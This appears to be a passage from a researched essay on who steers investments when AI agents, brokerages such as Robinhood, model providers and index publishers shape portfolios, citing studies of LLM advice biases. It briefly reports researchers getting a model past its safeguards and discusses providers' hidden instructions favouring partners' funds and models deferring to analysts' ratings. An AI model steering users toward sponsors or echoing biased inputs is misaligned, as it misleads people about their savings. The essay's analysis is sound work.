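Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed people who had managed their own investments before joining a large US robo-adviser. Afterward they held more index funds, paid lower fees and kept a smaller share of their money in their home country. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, rose. An early draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2018), identifies the service as Vanguard's and reports that it reduced clients' holdings in money market funds, whereas Schwab's robo-adviser made large allocations to cash.

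Utkus worked at Vanguard when they wrote that draft, and Vanguard specializes in index funds. Moving clients into those funds is steering, because it brings Vanguard business, but in this case the clients also gained. The harm from steering depends on whether the adviser makes its money from products that suit the client.

Robo-advisers have also reached people whom traditional advisers turn away. In 2015 Wealthfront cut its minimum account from $5,000 to $500, which let Reher and Sokolinski compare new clients before and after. The share of new clients from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution roughly doubled, rising by 16 percentage points. Before the cut, most new clients in this group invested exactly $5,000, which suggests that the minimum had kept others from joining. Afterward, most invested less. The poorest fifth of Americans did not join in greater numbers.

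Reher and Sokolinski compared robo portfolios with self-managed ones to estimate what the new clients gained. The robo portfolios were much better diversified and had an expected return 2 percentage points higher, partly because they took on more of the risks that markets reward. In their model, access to the service was worth 0.8 percent of lifetime consumption to the new clients. The gain was 1.7 percent for those over 55 and 0.6 percent for those under 35, many of whom would eventually have saved enough to meet the old minimum. Without the better diversification, the overall gain would have been 70 percent smaller. These gains are estimates rather than observed outcomes, and they apply to people who were already interested in automated investing. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues note in *AI Financial Advice* (2026) that general AI models, which people have taken up much faster than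 robo-advisers, are not designed to improve household finances in this way.

The favorable studies and the Schwab case use different benchmarks. Reher and Sokolinski ask whether clients do better than they would alone, while the SEC asked whether Schwab's clients could have earned more at the same risk. Both can be true of the same client. If a robo-adviser raises the expected return on a $100,000 account by 2 percentage points, the client can expect to earn an extra $2,000 a year. Idle cash that costs the client $350 would offset about a sixth of that gain. A client who looks only at how much the account has improved would have no reason to suspect the loss.

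## Brokerage platforms that host AI agents

Schwab's robo-adviser chose each client's portfolio, including how much to hold in cash. A broker that hosts AI agents leaves that choice to the agent, but it decides which models can trade, what information they receive, which investments they can buy and what the default settings are. Robinhood makes all of these decisions for the agents inside its app, and some of them for agents that customers bring from elsewhere.

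### What Robinhood decides

The settings below apply to Robinhood's built-in agents. The information comes from Robinhood's September announcement, Roberts's report on the launch and a later review by Finder, a comparison site that earns money from featured partners.

| Setting | Robinhood's choice | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8 at launch | Pick one, or connect an outside agent |
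| Price of the model | Luna free to the end of 2026, standard rates otherwise | Pay for a different model |
| Data | Dozens of sources included | Add services for $5 to $30 a month after a free month |
| Investments | Stocks, options and crypto, but no futures or event contracts | Nothing |
| Money within reach | One dedicated account | The deposit, and a cap on the size of trades |
| Approval before each trade | On | Turn it off at any time |

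Customers choose the model themselves, so the free offer probably matters more than the order of the models on the menu. Roberts describes Luna, the free model, as the lower-end one. Customers pay for the others by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Robinhood's executives expect most transactions to cost a negligible amount. If so, someone who trades once a month has little reason to settle for Luna, but the owner of an agent that researches the market all night has more reason to, because the agent uses far more tokens.

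When the free period ends, Robinhood will be able to measure how much the offer affected customers' choice of model. It could compare the choices of customers who sign up in late December and early January, and count how many of the December group stay with Luna once they have to pay. A large share might stay, since many savers in the Swedish pension plan kept their fund after its terms changed. The effect on investments also depends on how differently the models invest. Suppose that half of the $250 million in agent accounts ran on Luna only because it was free, and that another model would invest a tenth of each account differently. The free offer would then determine where $12.5 million is invested.

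The optional data services are expensive for accounts this small. Finder puts the number of agent accounts at about 200,000, which makes the average balance roughly $1,250. A $10 monthly subscription costs nearly 10 percent of that balance each year, and the $30 service costs 29 percent. The agent would have to raise its annual return by that many percentage points to cover the fee. Four of the nine services with published prices use options data, and none advertises a comparison of fund fees.

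Automation may lead owners to stop approving each order, which is the default. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered employees who tested the agent before its release, describes automations that can run as often as every minute, or 390 times in a normal US trading day. Nobody can review trades at that pace for long, so an owner who wants such a strategy will have to turn approval off.

On its product page *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood tells customers that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. It does control which investments agents can trade, the tools they use and the default settings, though it may have no say in which stocks they pick. Robinhood also treats the agent's decisions as the customer's own, although LexBlog considers it unsettled who legally counts as the adviser.

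### How outside agents connect

An outside agent connects to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol. Robinhood runs a server that offers a list of tools, each with a short description. The customer adds the server's address to an AI application such as Claude or ChatGPT and logs in to Robinhood to grant access. The application then gives the model the list of tools. To buy a stock, the model sends a request that names the tool and fills in the details, and the server carries out the request or rejects it.

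Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives the same address for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and several coding tools, and says customers can use it with any other application that supports the protocol. Robinhood therefore has much less control over the model in Agentic Trading than it does inside its app.

The brokerage decides what an agent can do. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from when agents could trade only stocks, lists ten tools. They let an agent view accounts and past orders, look up companies, get prices for up to 20 stocks at once, and simulate, place or cancel an order. None of them let an agent buy options. Robinhood has since added options and crypto but, according to Finder, still blocks crypto transfers and orders that combine several options.

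A broker can narrow an agent's access by removing a tool, limiting the number of requests or rejecting certain orders. It can end access by shutting down the server or canceling the agent's authorization. The protocol is open, so anyone can build software that uses it, but a broker doesn't have to let that software connect. An agent without a connection could try to log in to the broker's website as its owner would, but Schwab is blocking agents that do this.

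A broker can also influence an agent less visibly, through the information it provides. The employees' test agents could find and follow watchlists that Robinhood curates. If agents look for ideas in those lists, Robinhood could shift many portfolios by adding a fund to one of them, without changing any model. This is only a possibility, but an owner reviewing a single trade could not detect it.

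The two kinds of connection also differ in who can see and use customer data. An outside agent can trade only in its dedicated account, but it can read the balances, holdings and order history of every Robinhood account the customer has. The model provider's own terms govern that data. In the employee test, Robinhood's contract allowed the provider, Anthropic, to use the data only to run the agent, not to train models. Robinhood also logged every prompt, answer and action, so it could compare accounts, which no single owner can do.

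Approval, Robinhood's strictest check, is also weaker for outside agents, the ones the company controls least. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out the approval setting for these agents and that some customers do not have it yet.

### How Robinhood earns money

Robinhood charges no commission on stock trades. When a customer places an order, Robinhood usually sends it to a large trading firm, which fills the order and pays Robinhood. This arrangement, called payment for order flow, rewards a broker for each additional trade, whether or not the trade helps the customer.

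Trading brought in $867 million of Robinhood's $1.424 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 61 percent, according to EconoTimes. Options accounted for $399 million, more than three times the $121 million from stocks. Event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens, brought in $173 million, and crypto $120 million. These totals depend on how much customers traded, so they don't measure what Robinhood earns from a single order of each kind.

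Most of Robinhood's remaining revenue is interest. For the same quarter of 2025, it reported $456 million of net interest revenue and $88 million of other revenue, much of it from Gold memberships. Robinhood earns interest on customers' cash and on margin loans, which let customers invest borrowed money, and it also earns money by lending out securities. It can therefore make money when an agent trades often, borrows or leaves cash idle.

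If an agent puts its owner's $5,000 in an index fund and holds it for 30 years, Robinhood gets one order and perhaps some income from lending the shares. Another agent with $5,000 might sell everything and buy something new every month. Its sales and purchases would total about $120,000 a year if the account keeps its value, and Robinhood could collect a payment on every order.

Robinhood may make little profit on the models themselves, and none if the standard token rate it charges equals what it pays the provider. It could then find it worthwhile to subsidize free use of Luna for the trades it brings in, though OpenAI may be bearing some of the cost.

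Robinhood also has incentives to favor particular products. It owns Rothera, an exchange for event contracts. According to 金融界, finance chief Shiv Verma told investors in October that Robinhood had also received 1 percent stakes in Crypto.com and OG.com, two partners in that business. The stakes can grow to 10 percent, depending on how far the partnership develops. Tenev also described prompts that offer banking and credit when the app detects that they suit a customer. Such prompts would be effective in an agent that already has the customer's financial information.

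Robinhood has mixed incentives for hosting AI agents. It runs an automated investing service that charges a small percentage of the money it manages, and The Information notes that agents could draw customers away from Robinhood's other products. If a customer moves $5,000 from that service to an agent account, Robinhood loses a steady fee and earns income that depends on trading instead.

### Whether the incentives have affected the agents

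Robinhood has put its own revenue ahead of its customers before, according to the SEC. In December 2020, the SEC charged it with misleading customers about payment for order flow between 2015 and late 2018. The SEC found that the unusually high payments Robinhood received led to worse prices for its customers, which cost them $34.1 million even after counting what they saved on commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case concerned where Robinhood sent orders, not which investments customers chose, and it predates the agents by years.

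The volume of trading in agent accounts is suggestive but weak evidence. Finder reports more than $1.6 billion of trades in accounts that held about $250 million in late October. Agents made those trades in about half a year, and the volume would have been close to $250 million if each owner had bought investments once and kept them. But the first customers had to connect their own software, and people willing to do that were probably active traders already. The $1.6 billion is also a notional figure, which can count options at the value of the underlying shares instead of the much smaller price of the option.

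Several of Robinhood's choices run against its short-term interest. Its built-in agents require approval by default, which slows trading. It first let outside agents trade only stocks, although options bring in far more revenue. Agents still can't trade event contracts, so the stakes in Crypto.com and OG.com give Robinhood no reason yet to influence what agents buy. Robinhood later added options and crypto, which is consistent with its incentive to increase trading revenue but also with ordinary customer demand.

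Internal documents would be better evidence, as in the Schwab case, where they showed why the firm chose the cash share it did. Robinhood could also offer the same model to two random groups of customers and display the options data services to only one. If that group traded more options and earned no more for the same risk, the display would be steering customers at their expense.

### How other platforms differ

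According to Finder, Webull lets outside agents trade more kinds of investments than Robinhood does, including futures and event contracts. This gives the agents' owners more choice but also more ways to lose money quickly. SoFi offers a more limited tool, Composer, which carries out strategies the customer has already reviewed. Roberts reports that customers of Public, another brokerage, can connect their own agents, but Finder describes Public's AI as built into the app.

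Customers of Coinbase and eToro bring their own agents, so these platforms have less influence through the models they offer and more through the tools. Schwab is testing a single model, which leaves its customers less choice than those of Coinbase or eToro.

Scalable Capital, a German broker, has a different incentive because the European Union has banned payment for order flow. Germany's temporary exemption ended on June 30, 2026. A European broker can still profit from frequent trading by charging a fee for each trade, but the customer can see that fee.

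### When a model provider becomes the platform

A model provider can also deal with owners directly. Around the time Robinhood first admitted outside agents, OpenAI gave ChatGPT features that could read and analyze a user's financial data. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* notes that these features could not yet trade. An owner who connects ChatGPT to Robinhood can discuss goals, compare funds and place orders without leaving ChatGPT, while the trades happen at Robinhood.

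Professional advisers may come to rely on providers in a similar way. In October J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026) announced that its subsidiary 55ip would bring its tax software into Claude for Financial Advisors, an Anthropic product. Such software helps an adviser sell a client's holdings and move the client into a new portfolio with a smaller tax bill. This can benefit the client, but it could also favor J.P. Morgan, which sells its own funds. For example, a client might owe $2,000 in tax on a move to any new portfolio. If the software cuts this to $500 but works only with certain portfolios, those portfolios have a $1,500 advantage over the others, regardless of their fees or returns.

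The partnership alone does not show that Claude recommends J.P. Morgan's funds. A researcher could test this by giving Claude the same client records with and without the tax software connected, then comparing the funds it suggests. Whether rival fund companies can connect on the same terms would also matter. If Anthropic decides which partners an adviser sees first, it has the same kind of influence that Robinhood has through its list of data services.

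### Changing the model or the broker

If owners can replace the model more easily than the broker, the broker should have the stronger position. The model does seem easier to replace inside Robinhood's app, where setting up an agent with a different one takes a few taps and the money stays in place. The agent's memory of the customer's holdings and past conversations may also carry over, since Robinhood kept a copy in the employee test.

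Leaving Robinhood takes more work, partly because fractional shares cannot move to another broker. If an agent puts $500 into each of ten companies whose shares cost $300, the owner has one and two-thirds shares of each. The owner can transfer the whole shares but has to sell the fractions, which make up $2,000 of the $5,000 account, and may owe tax on any gains. However, the average balance is about $1,250, so many owners could sell everything and transfer the cash. Their other accounts at Robinhood may be a stronger reason to stay.

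An agent from outside the brokerage can be harder for its owner to replace than the broker. An owner who has used ChatGPT for years can connect it to a second broker and keep the conversations, instructions and habits built up over that time, but would lose some of them by switching to another assistant. A broker that doesn't accept popular assistants therefore risks losing these customers.

Robinhood has shown that it can add a new model supplier quickly. Its employees tested the agent on a single Anthropic model, but by the September launch it also offered OpenAI's models, one of them free. However, all the models in the launch demonstration came from these two companies. Robinhood can drop a model or add its own tools and instructions, but it relies on the provider's training for how the model compares funds.

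## Model providers: what they can change and what their models recommend

When an agent's data includes two funds, the model determines which one ranks higher. The provider shaped how the model ranks funds in training and can change it later without the owner's permission. This influence extends well beyond agents that trade. Choukhmane and colleagues cite industry surveys in which about half of American and British adults said they had used AI models for financial guidance.

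### How a provider can change an investment

A model first learns from a large amount of text, and it knows more about companies that the text covers often. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites research in which US-trained models made systematically more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms, which the researchers attributed to uneven training data.

The provider then trains the model further on answers that people or other models have rated. If the raters give high ratings to confident answers that name a particular fund, the model will name funds more often, even if nobody at the company was thinking about investing. Hidden instructions can change the model's answers faster than training. One added sentence, such as a request to mention a partner's funds first, could affect every conversation in the provider's own app the same day.

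| Route | What the provider could do | What an owner could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Include more text about some companies than others | Almost nothing |
| Training on preferred answers | Reward answers that favor one kind of investment | Almost nothing |
| Hidden instructions | Tell the model which products to mention first | Nothing, unless the instructions leak |
| Choice of sources | Decide which websites a search reaches | The sources the app lists, but not the missing ones |
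| New version | Replace the model | A new name, but not a new preference |
| Refusals | Block a request or pass it to another model | The refusal, and the switch if the app announces it |
| Price | Charge more for one model than another | The price |
| Withdrawal | Switch the model off | The outage |

Even an owner who suspected a small change would have trouble confirming it. Choukhmane and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each request for advice five times. For the median person, the share of savings it recommended putting in stocks varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With that much variation, an owner would have to ask the old and new versions the same question about 85 times each to distinguish a 2-point difference from chance.

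### The June 2026 order

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, *Fortune*). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

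The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The US stock market had closed at 4 p.m., so the owner of an agent that traded only stocks had the weekend to find another model. Crypto trades through the weekend, so an agent that traded it could have stopped halfway through a strategy. Owners would have kept their investments either way, and they could have switched to Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. Robinhood had started admitting outside agents only 16 days earlier, so the order probably interrupted few of its customers' agents.

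The government issued an order restricting Anthropic after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, so much of the public account of the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic.

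The dispute was about hacking, not investing, but it showed that one letter to one company can stop every agent that runs on a particular model. This is a veto, like Schwab's blocking of agents. It is easy to notice and, while other models remain available, fairly easy to get around.

The government also influenced how Fable 5 behaved after it returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with officials to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. An owner whose agent writes code to test a trading strategy could therefore pay for Fable 5 and get some of the work from Opus 4.8. A government that wanted to keep money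 out of certain companies could demand a classifier that blocks orders for their shares, though there is no sign that US officials sought anything like this.

### Advice over a simulated lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser, to find out what a model recommends when nobody interferes. The first message described their finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to invest their savings. The economists kept 952 respondents after removing those whose answers were too vague or looked AI-generated. The messages were short. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

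The economists then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 90. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2 the messages of a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the simulated person's figures filled in. GPT-5.2 replied in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts for spending and four kinds of investment. Random draws for wages, job losses and market returns then determined the person's circumstances at the start of the next year. The results describe people who follow the advice exactly every year, which few real people would do.

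The advice would have moved most respondents toward what economists usually recommend. Respondents held an average of about 30 percent of their wealth in stocks, and a third owned none. A single round of advice would have raised the average share by about 5 percentage points. Simulated people who followed the advice every year held about 65 percent in stocks on average, and the share declined after about age 45. Nearly all of their stock holdings were in diversified funds. They also saved far more and reached retirement with more than $1 million. Virtually all of them had more than $10,000 by age 30, while over 20 percent of respondents in every age group had less than that.

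GPT-5.2 was weaker on the details. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model told them to cut their spending by a similar proportion even if they had ample savings. It relied on rules of thumb, so 31 percent of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, and over 98 percent of retirement withdrawals were 4 percent of assets or less. It also rarely told people to rebalance, so if a rising market increased their share of stocks, that share usually stayed high.

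The economists summarized the advice by working out what preferences would lead a person to choose it freely. That person would have a discount factor of 1.034, meaning that they would value spending next year slightly more than spending today. Most people are less patient. Advice from Google's Gemini 3 Flash implied a factor of 1.054, and advice from GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, implied 1.032. The advice from all three models implied nearly the same aversion to risk and followed the same rules of thumb. An owner who changed providers would have ended up with much the same split between stocks and safer investments. This suggests that the split does not depend on one company's choices, but it also means that a mistake in it would shift many portfolios in the same direction.

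GPT-5.2's advice led to $60,000, or 4.1 percent, less wealth at age 60 when women wrote the messages than when men did, mainly because it recommended fewer stocks to women. To find out why, the economists took the 83 percent of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the start. With the same label, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was 0.96 percentage points lower for messages written by women. With the same text, the female label lowered it by 0.54 points. For someone with $100,000, that means $960 and $540 less in those funds. About two-thirds of the combined 1.5-point gap therefore came from what people wrote and one-third from how the model responded to the label. These figures cover one year's advice, so they do not directly explain the lifetime gap. Labels for race made no measurable difference.

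### Similar portfolios for different clients

Advice that is sensible on average can still suit individual clients poorly. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 hypothetical clients whose ages, incomes, savings and attitudes to risk varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products, once with web search and once without.

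Ross and Lo measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared portfolio shares. An equal split among all 20 products scores 0.05 (20 × 0.05²), an equal split among five scores 0.20, and a portfolio with a single product scores 1.

The similarity measure compares two clients' portfolios product by product. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each product, then divides by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose one client has 60 percent in a stock fund and 40 percent in a bond fund, and another has the reverse. The smaller shares add up to 80 and the larger ones to 120, so the score is 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no product in common score 0.

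| Model | Concentration without search | With search | Similarity without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Web search spread each client's money more widely, but with the three newer models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. Two clients with a similarity score of 0.36 have about 53 percent of their money in the same products, compared with about 60 percent at a score of 0.43. Ross and Lo suggest that searching steers the models toward the same current products. If so, whoever ranks the search results has some influence over every client's portfolio.

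With search, GPT-5.4's portfolios became less personal, but its explanations seemed at least as personal, so an owner would be unlikely to notice the change from reading them. Ross and Lo had models from Anthropic and Google compare the reasons GPT-5.4 gave with and without search. These models judged that the reasoning with search fit the client better 37 percent of the time, and that neither version fit better 60 percent of the time.

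Ross and Lo also tested which facts about a client affected the portfolio. They fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's details, then squared each detail's share of the predictive weight and added up the results. A score of 1 would mean that only one detail mattered. GPT-4o's stock allocations scored 0.78. Across most of the models, the client's self-reported risk tolerance carried between 57 and 88 percent of the weight, and income carried very little. GPT-5.4 used more of the profile. When GPT-4o could use search, its cash allocations depended much less on a single detail, but its stock allocations depended on one slightly more.

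The study covers only OpenAI's models, but it shows how much a new version can change the portfolios they recommend. GPT-5.4 considered more of each client's circumstances than GPT-4o did, yet its portfolios were more alike. Similar portfolios are not always bad, since one low-cost, diversified fund can suit many people. The smaller GPT-5.4 models also built somewhat different portfolios from the full model, so if a provider raises the price of its best model beyond what some owners can afford, their investments may change too.

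### Agreement with analysts

A model's sources can affect its opinion as well as its choice of products. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) collected 8,868 reports on individual companies by professional analysts. The first sentence of each report gave the analyst's rating, which was bullish in 72 percent of the reports and bearish in only 26 reports. Earlier research attributes such optimism to analysts' overconfidence and their ties to investment banking.

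Hu and Zhao had AI models read each report and give their own rating, with and without the first sentence, which stated the analyst's rating. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4 percent of the time without that sentence and 94.6 percent with it. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement rose from 79.5 to 90.6 percent. High agreement without the rating is unsurprising because the rest of the report usually supports it. The increase is more informative because it came from one sentence in a document of about 4,000 tokens. The models also tended to follow false ratings that Hu and Zhao inserted.

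Agreeing with the analysts did not make the models more accurate. Hu and Zhao graded the ratings against later stock returns, classifying 30 percent of the returns as bullish, 40 percent as neutral and 30 percent as bearish. Models that saw the analyst's rating were right about 33 percent of the time, roughly as often as the analysts. A model that always answered "neutral" would have been right 40 percent of the time.

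A provider that licensed one bank's research for its model could pass that bank's optimism on to millions of owners without changing the model. The bank would gain influence over their money, even if the provider didn't intend it.

### Favored companies, sectors and sponsors

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models for built-in preferences about 427 large American companies. They gave each model equally strong arguments for buying and selling a stock, and asked for a decision ten times. The score is the difference between buys and sells, divided by ten, so a model that splits evenly scores 0 and one that gives the same answer nine times scores 0.8.

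The results varied widely by provider. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.84 for technology companies and 0.63 for basic materials. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave its most one-sided recommendations on energy and Alibaba's Qwen3 on utilities, while GPT-4.1 showed no significant difference between sectors. Four of the six models gave significantly more one-sided recommendations on larger companies. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies and suggest that it arises because the training data contains more about them. However, a model that always recommended selling would score as high as one that always recommended buying, so a high score doesn't show that a model favors a company.

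The companies that train these models would benefit if money flowed into AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models open-ended questions about what to invest in, and AI appeared in 41 percent of the five-item lists the models gave. This result alone does not show bias, because nobody knows the right percentage and AI may well have been a good investment.

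Their salary experiment is better evidence of bias, although it did not involve shares. They gave the models the details of real jobs and changed only the title, from an ordinary one to a closely matched AI one. The new title raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent, but the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7 percent more. If the models judged companies in a similar way, agents would overpay for AI shares, but Trabelsi and colleagues did not test that.

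They also did not test whether a model favors the company that made it. Kahn reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a public listing by June 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The filing makes the question more pressing, because a listing would let an agent that runs on Claude buy shares in Claude's developer. Researchers could adapt the job-title experiment by giving several providers' models identical accounts and changing only the company's name. If Claude rated the accounts higher under Anthropic's name, and GPT models did so under OpenAI's, that would be strong evidence of favoritism.

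Sponsors could gain from much smaller changes. Fewer than 3 percent of the respondents in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey mentioned a specific fund or stock ticker, but GPT-5.2 named Vanguard products in 7 percent of its answers and BlackRock's iShares in 3.4 percent. Vanguard is famous for low fees, so the model could easily have learned to mention it from ordinary financial writing. Nothing in the study suggests that either company paid to appear. But people who asked only how to divide their savings sometimes received a brand name too, and a provider could charge companies for these mentions.

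### Whether AI traders move together

Shared preferences matter most when they cause many agents to trade in the same direction. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three models agreed on whether to buy or sell a stock on the same day. They agreed to buy in 97.0 percent of these cases in calm markets and in 95.6 percent after the market had fallen over the previous month.

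Zhang converts the agreement into an effective number of independent models,

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. With ρ at 0.96, three models were worth only 1.03. A majority vote among them was right 59.9 percent of the time, about the same as a single model. Three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9 percent.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models agree, because Zhang left out recommendations to hold. DeepSeek recommended selling 205 times over the whole period, more than a quarter of its calls, but very few of those are among the 189 occasions. So on nearly every day that DeepSeek recommended selling a stock, at least one other model must have recommended holding it or made no recommendation. The unanimous buy recommendations also almost guarantee a high error correlation, since models that all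 recommend buying a stock are either all right or all wrong. Even so, the models all tended not to recommend selling, especially Claude, which did so in only 20 of its 1,109 calls.

Zhang summarizes other research with similar findings. One study compared more than 300 models and found that their errors were substantially correlated, even across providers, and most strongly among the larger and more accurate models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike. A study of real trading found that orders for shares in hard-to-analyze companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Investors may have begun to rely on the same models, which would explain the change, although other market changes at the time could have contributed.

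Similar advice does not necessarily lead to simultaneous trades. Gong treats the similarity of agents and the coupling of their trades as separate features of a market. If a million people hear that they should own more stocks and act on it over a year, prices have time to adjust, whereas a million agents that check the same signal every minute could all place their orders in a single morning. There is fairly good evidence that models give similar advice, but little that AI agents already move real markets together. Robinhood's agent accounts, at $250 million, are too small to have moved the share prices of large companies.

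### Competition, better prompts and good advice

Competition between providers is one reason to worry less about them. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to remove it from subscriptions and charge for it by use. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that an online backlash led Anthropic to keep it in subscriptions until July 12. Anthropic then extended the date by another week, and from July 20 it permanently included the model in its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

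Competition worked quickly there because every customer could see the price. But customers who cannot detect a 2-point tilt toward one company's funds will not leave because of it, so a rival gains little by avoiding one. Switching providers also does nothing about tilts that all the leading models share. It could help with the sector preferences that Lee and colleagues found, because those differ between providers, but an owner would first need to know about them.

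The owner's instructions are a stronger safeguard. Someone who tells an agent to buy a particular fund every month leaves the model almost nothing to decide. More detailed instructions can also improve general advice. Choukhmane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a prompt that listed each simulated person's finances and told it to act as a professional adviser. The implied discount factor fell from 1.034 to a more ordinary 0.99, and the simulated people cut their spending less deeply after losing a job. The model still failed to rebalance their portfolios.

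Few people write prompts like that, and those who know least about finance may benefit least from the prompts they do write. Messages from respondents who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions led to $46,000 less wealth at age 60. Messages from people who had never asked an AI for financial advice led to $100,000 less wealth. A provider has the most influence over owners who don't already know what they want, and the prompt does less to protect them.

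The quality of the average advice also counts in the providers' favor. If a model persuades someone with no stocks to buy a diversified fund, the benefit could easily outweigh a small tilt. But the simulation treated all diversified stock funds as a single investment. GPT-5.2 could have recommended the most expensive index fund on the market every time without changing the results for equity shares and savings. A provider could give excellent advice about how much to hold in stocks and still steer owners to whichever fund paid it.

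### Accidental tilt and deliberate steering

None of these studies documents a provider deliberately steering people's investments for its own benefit. They were unlikely to find one, because they compare models' answers and don't examine contracts, training instructions or internal messages. The patterns they found mostly have innocent explanations. Large companies get more press coverage, and analysts are optimistic. Much human financial advice treats men and women differently, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to want its models to recommend slightly fewer stocks to women.

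Adding "I am a woman" to a message lowered the share of stocks GPT-5.2 recommended, and OpenAI can now read about this result. If a later model does the same, the company will find it harder to call it an oversight, though leaving a known flaw in place is still different from creating one for profit.

Providers can steer how their models handle investment requests. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's safeguards in under three weeks and began sending some requests to a different model. It did this openly and for security reasons, but the same methods would work on requests to buy a fund. Some providers also have business relationships that could give them a motive to steer, such as Anthropic's partnership with J.P. Morgan's tax-software subsidiary.

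Timing could help distinguish intent from accident. If a model began to recommend a fund company more often just after its provider signed a deal with that company, and rival models did not, the change would be unlikely to be accidental. Proving intent would probably require internal records like those the SEC had in the Schwab case.

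## Investment rules written once and followed by many

A model provider has to retrain a model or edit its hidden instructions to change what agents buy, but the writer of a popular investment rule only has to change a document that others have agreed to follow. Index publishers and the designers of retirement funds and model portfolios have moved money this way for years, often without owning or managing any of it.

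### How an index publisher moves money

An index fund has to hold the securities in its index, so the index's publisher influences what the fund buys without placing any orders. Suppose funds with $5 trillion track an index, and the publisher adds a company at a weight of 1 percent. The funds then buy $50 billion of the company's shares and sell about 1 percent of each of their other holdings to pay for them.

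Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk (2019), in *Steering capital*, argue that people who buy index funds have in effect delegated their investment decisions to the index publishers. Stock indices began as newspaper features, and a fund manager who disliked a change to one could largely ignore it, but index funds have to follow it. More than $3.1 trillion flowed into index funds between 2006 and 2018, while almost $3.2 trillion flowed out of actively managed share funds. By 2017, MSCI, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell each had about 26 percent of the index industry's revenue.

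Many firms can calculate an index, but few can get investors to follow it. People in the industry told Petry and colleagues that indices are like bottled water, nearly identical products that sell at very different prices because of the brand. The established indices also have long performance records and large futures markets, which make them hard to abandon.

Companies and governments sometimes change their plans to suit an index. In 2018 Unilever dropped a plan to move to a single headquarters in the Netherlands after investors objected. The move would have taken it out of the FTSE 100, and funds that track the index would have had to sell its shares. In 2015 Peru's finance minister hurried to New York on rumors that MSCI would downgrade the country's stock market. Peru changed its market regulations and kept its status. The influence formula would miss both cases, because the threat of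 losing investment changed decisions before any money moved.

Publishers also have more discretion than the word "index" suggests. In 2008 the committee that runs the S&P 500 kept the insurer AIG in the index after a government rescue, even though AIG no longer met its rule that the public must hold at least half of a company's shares. The committee feared that dropping AIG would hurt the market. It scrapped the rule in 2019.

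Petry and colleagues rely on examples and 13 interviews, so their evidence is better for explaining how index publishers steer money than for measuring how much they steer. They report that investors used MSCI's indices as benchmarks for $14.8 trillion, but that figure includes money in active funds, which can depart from the index.

### New entry rules for SpaceX

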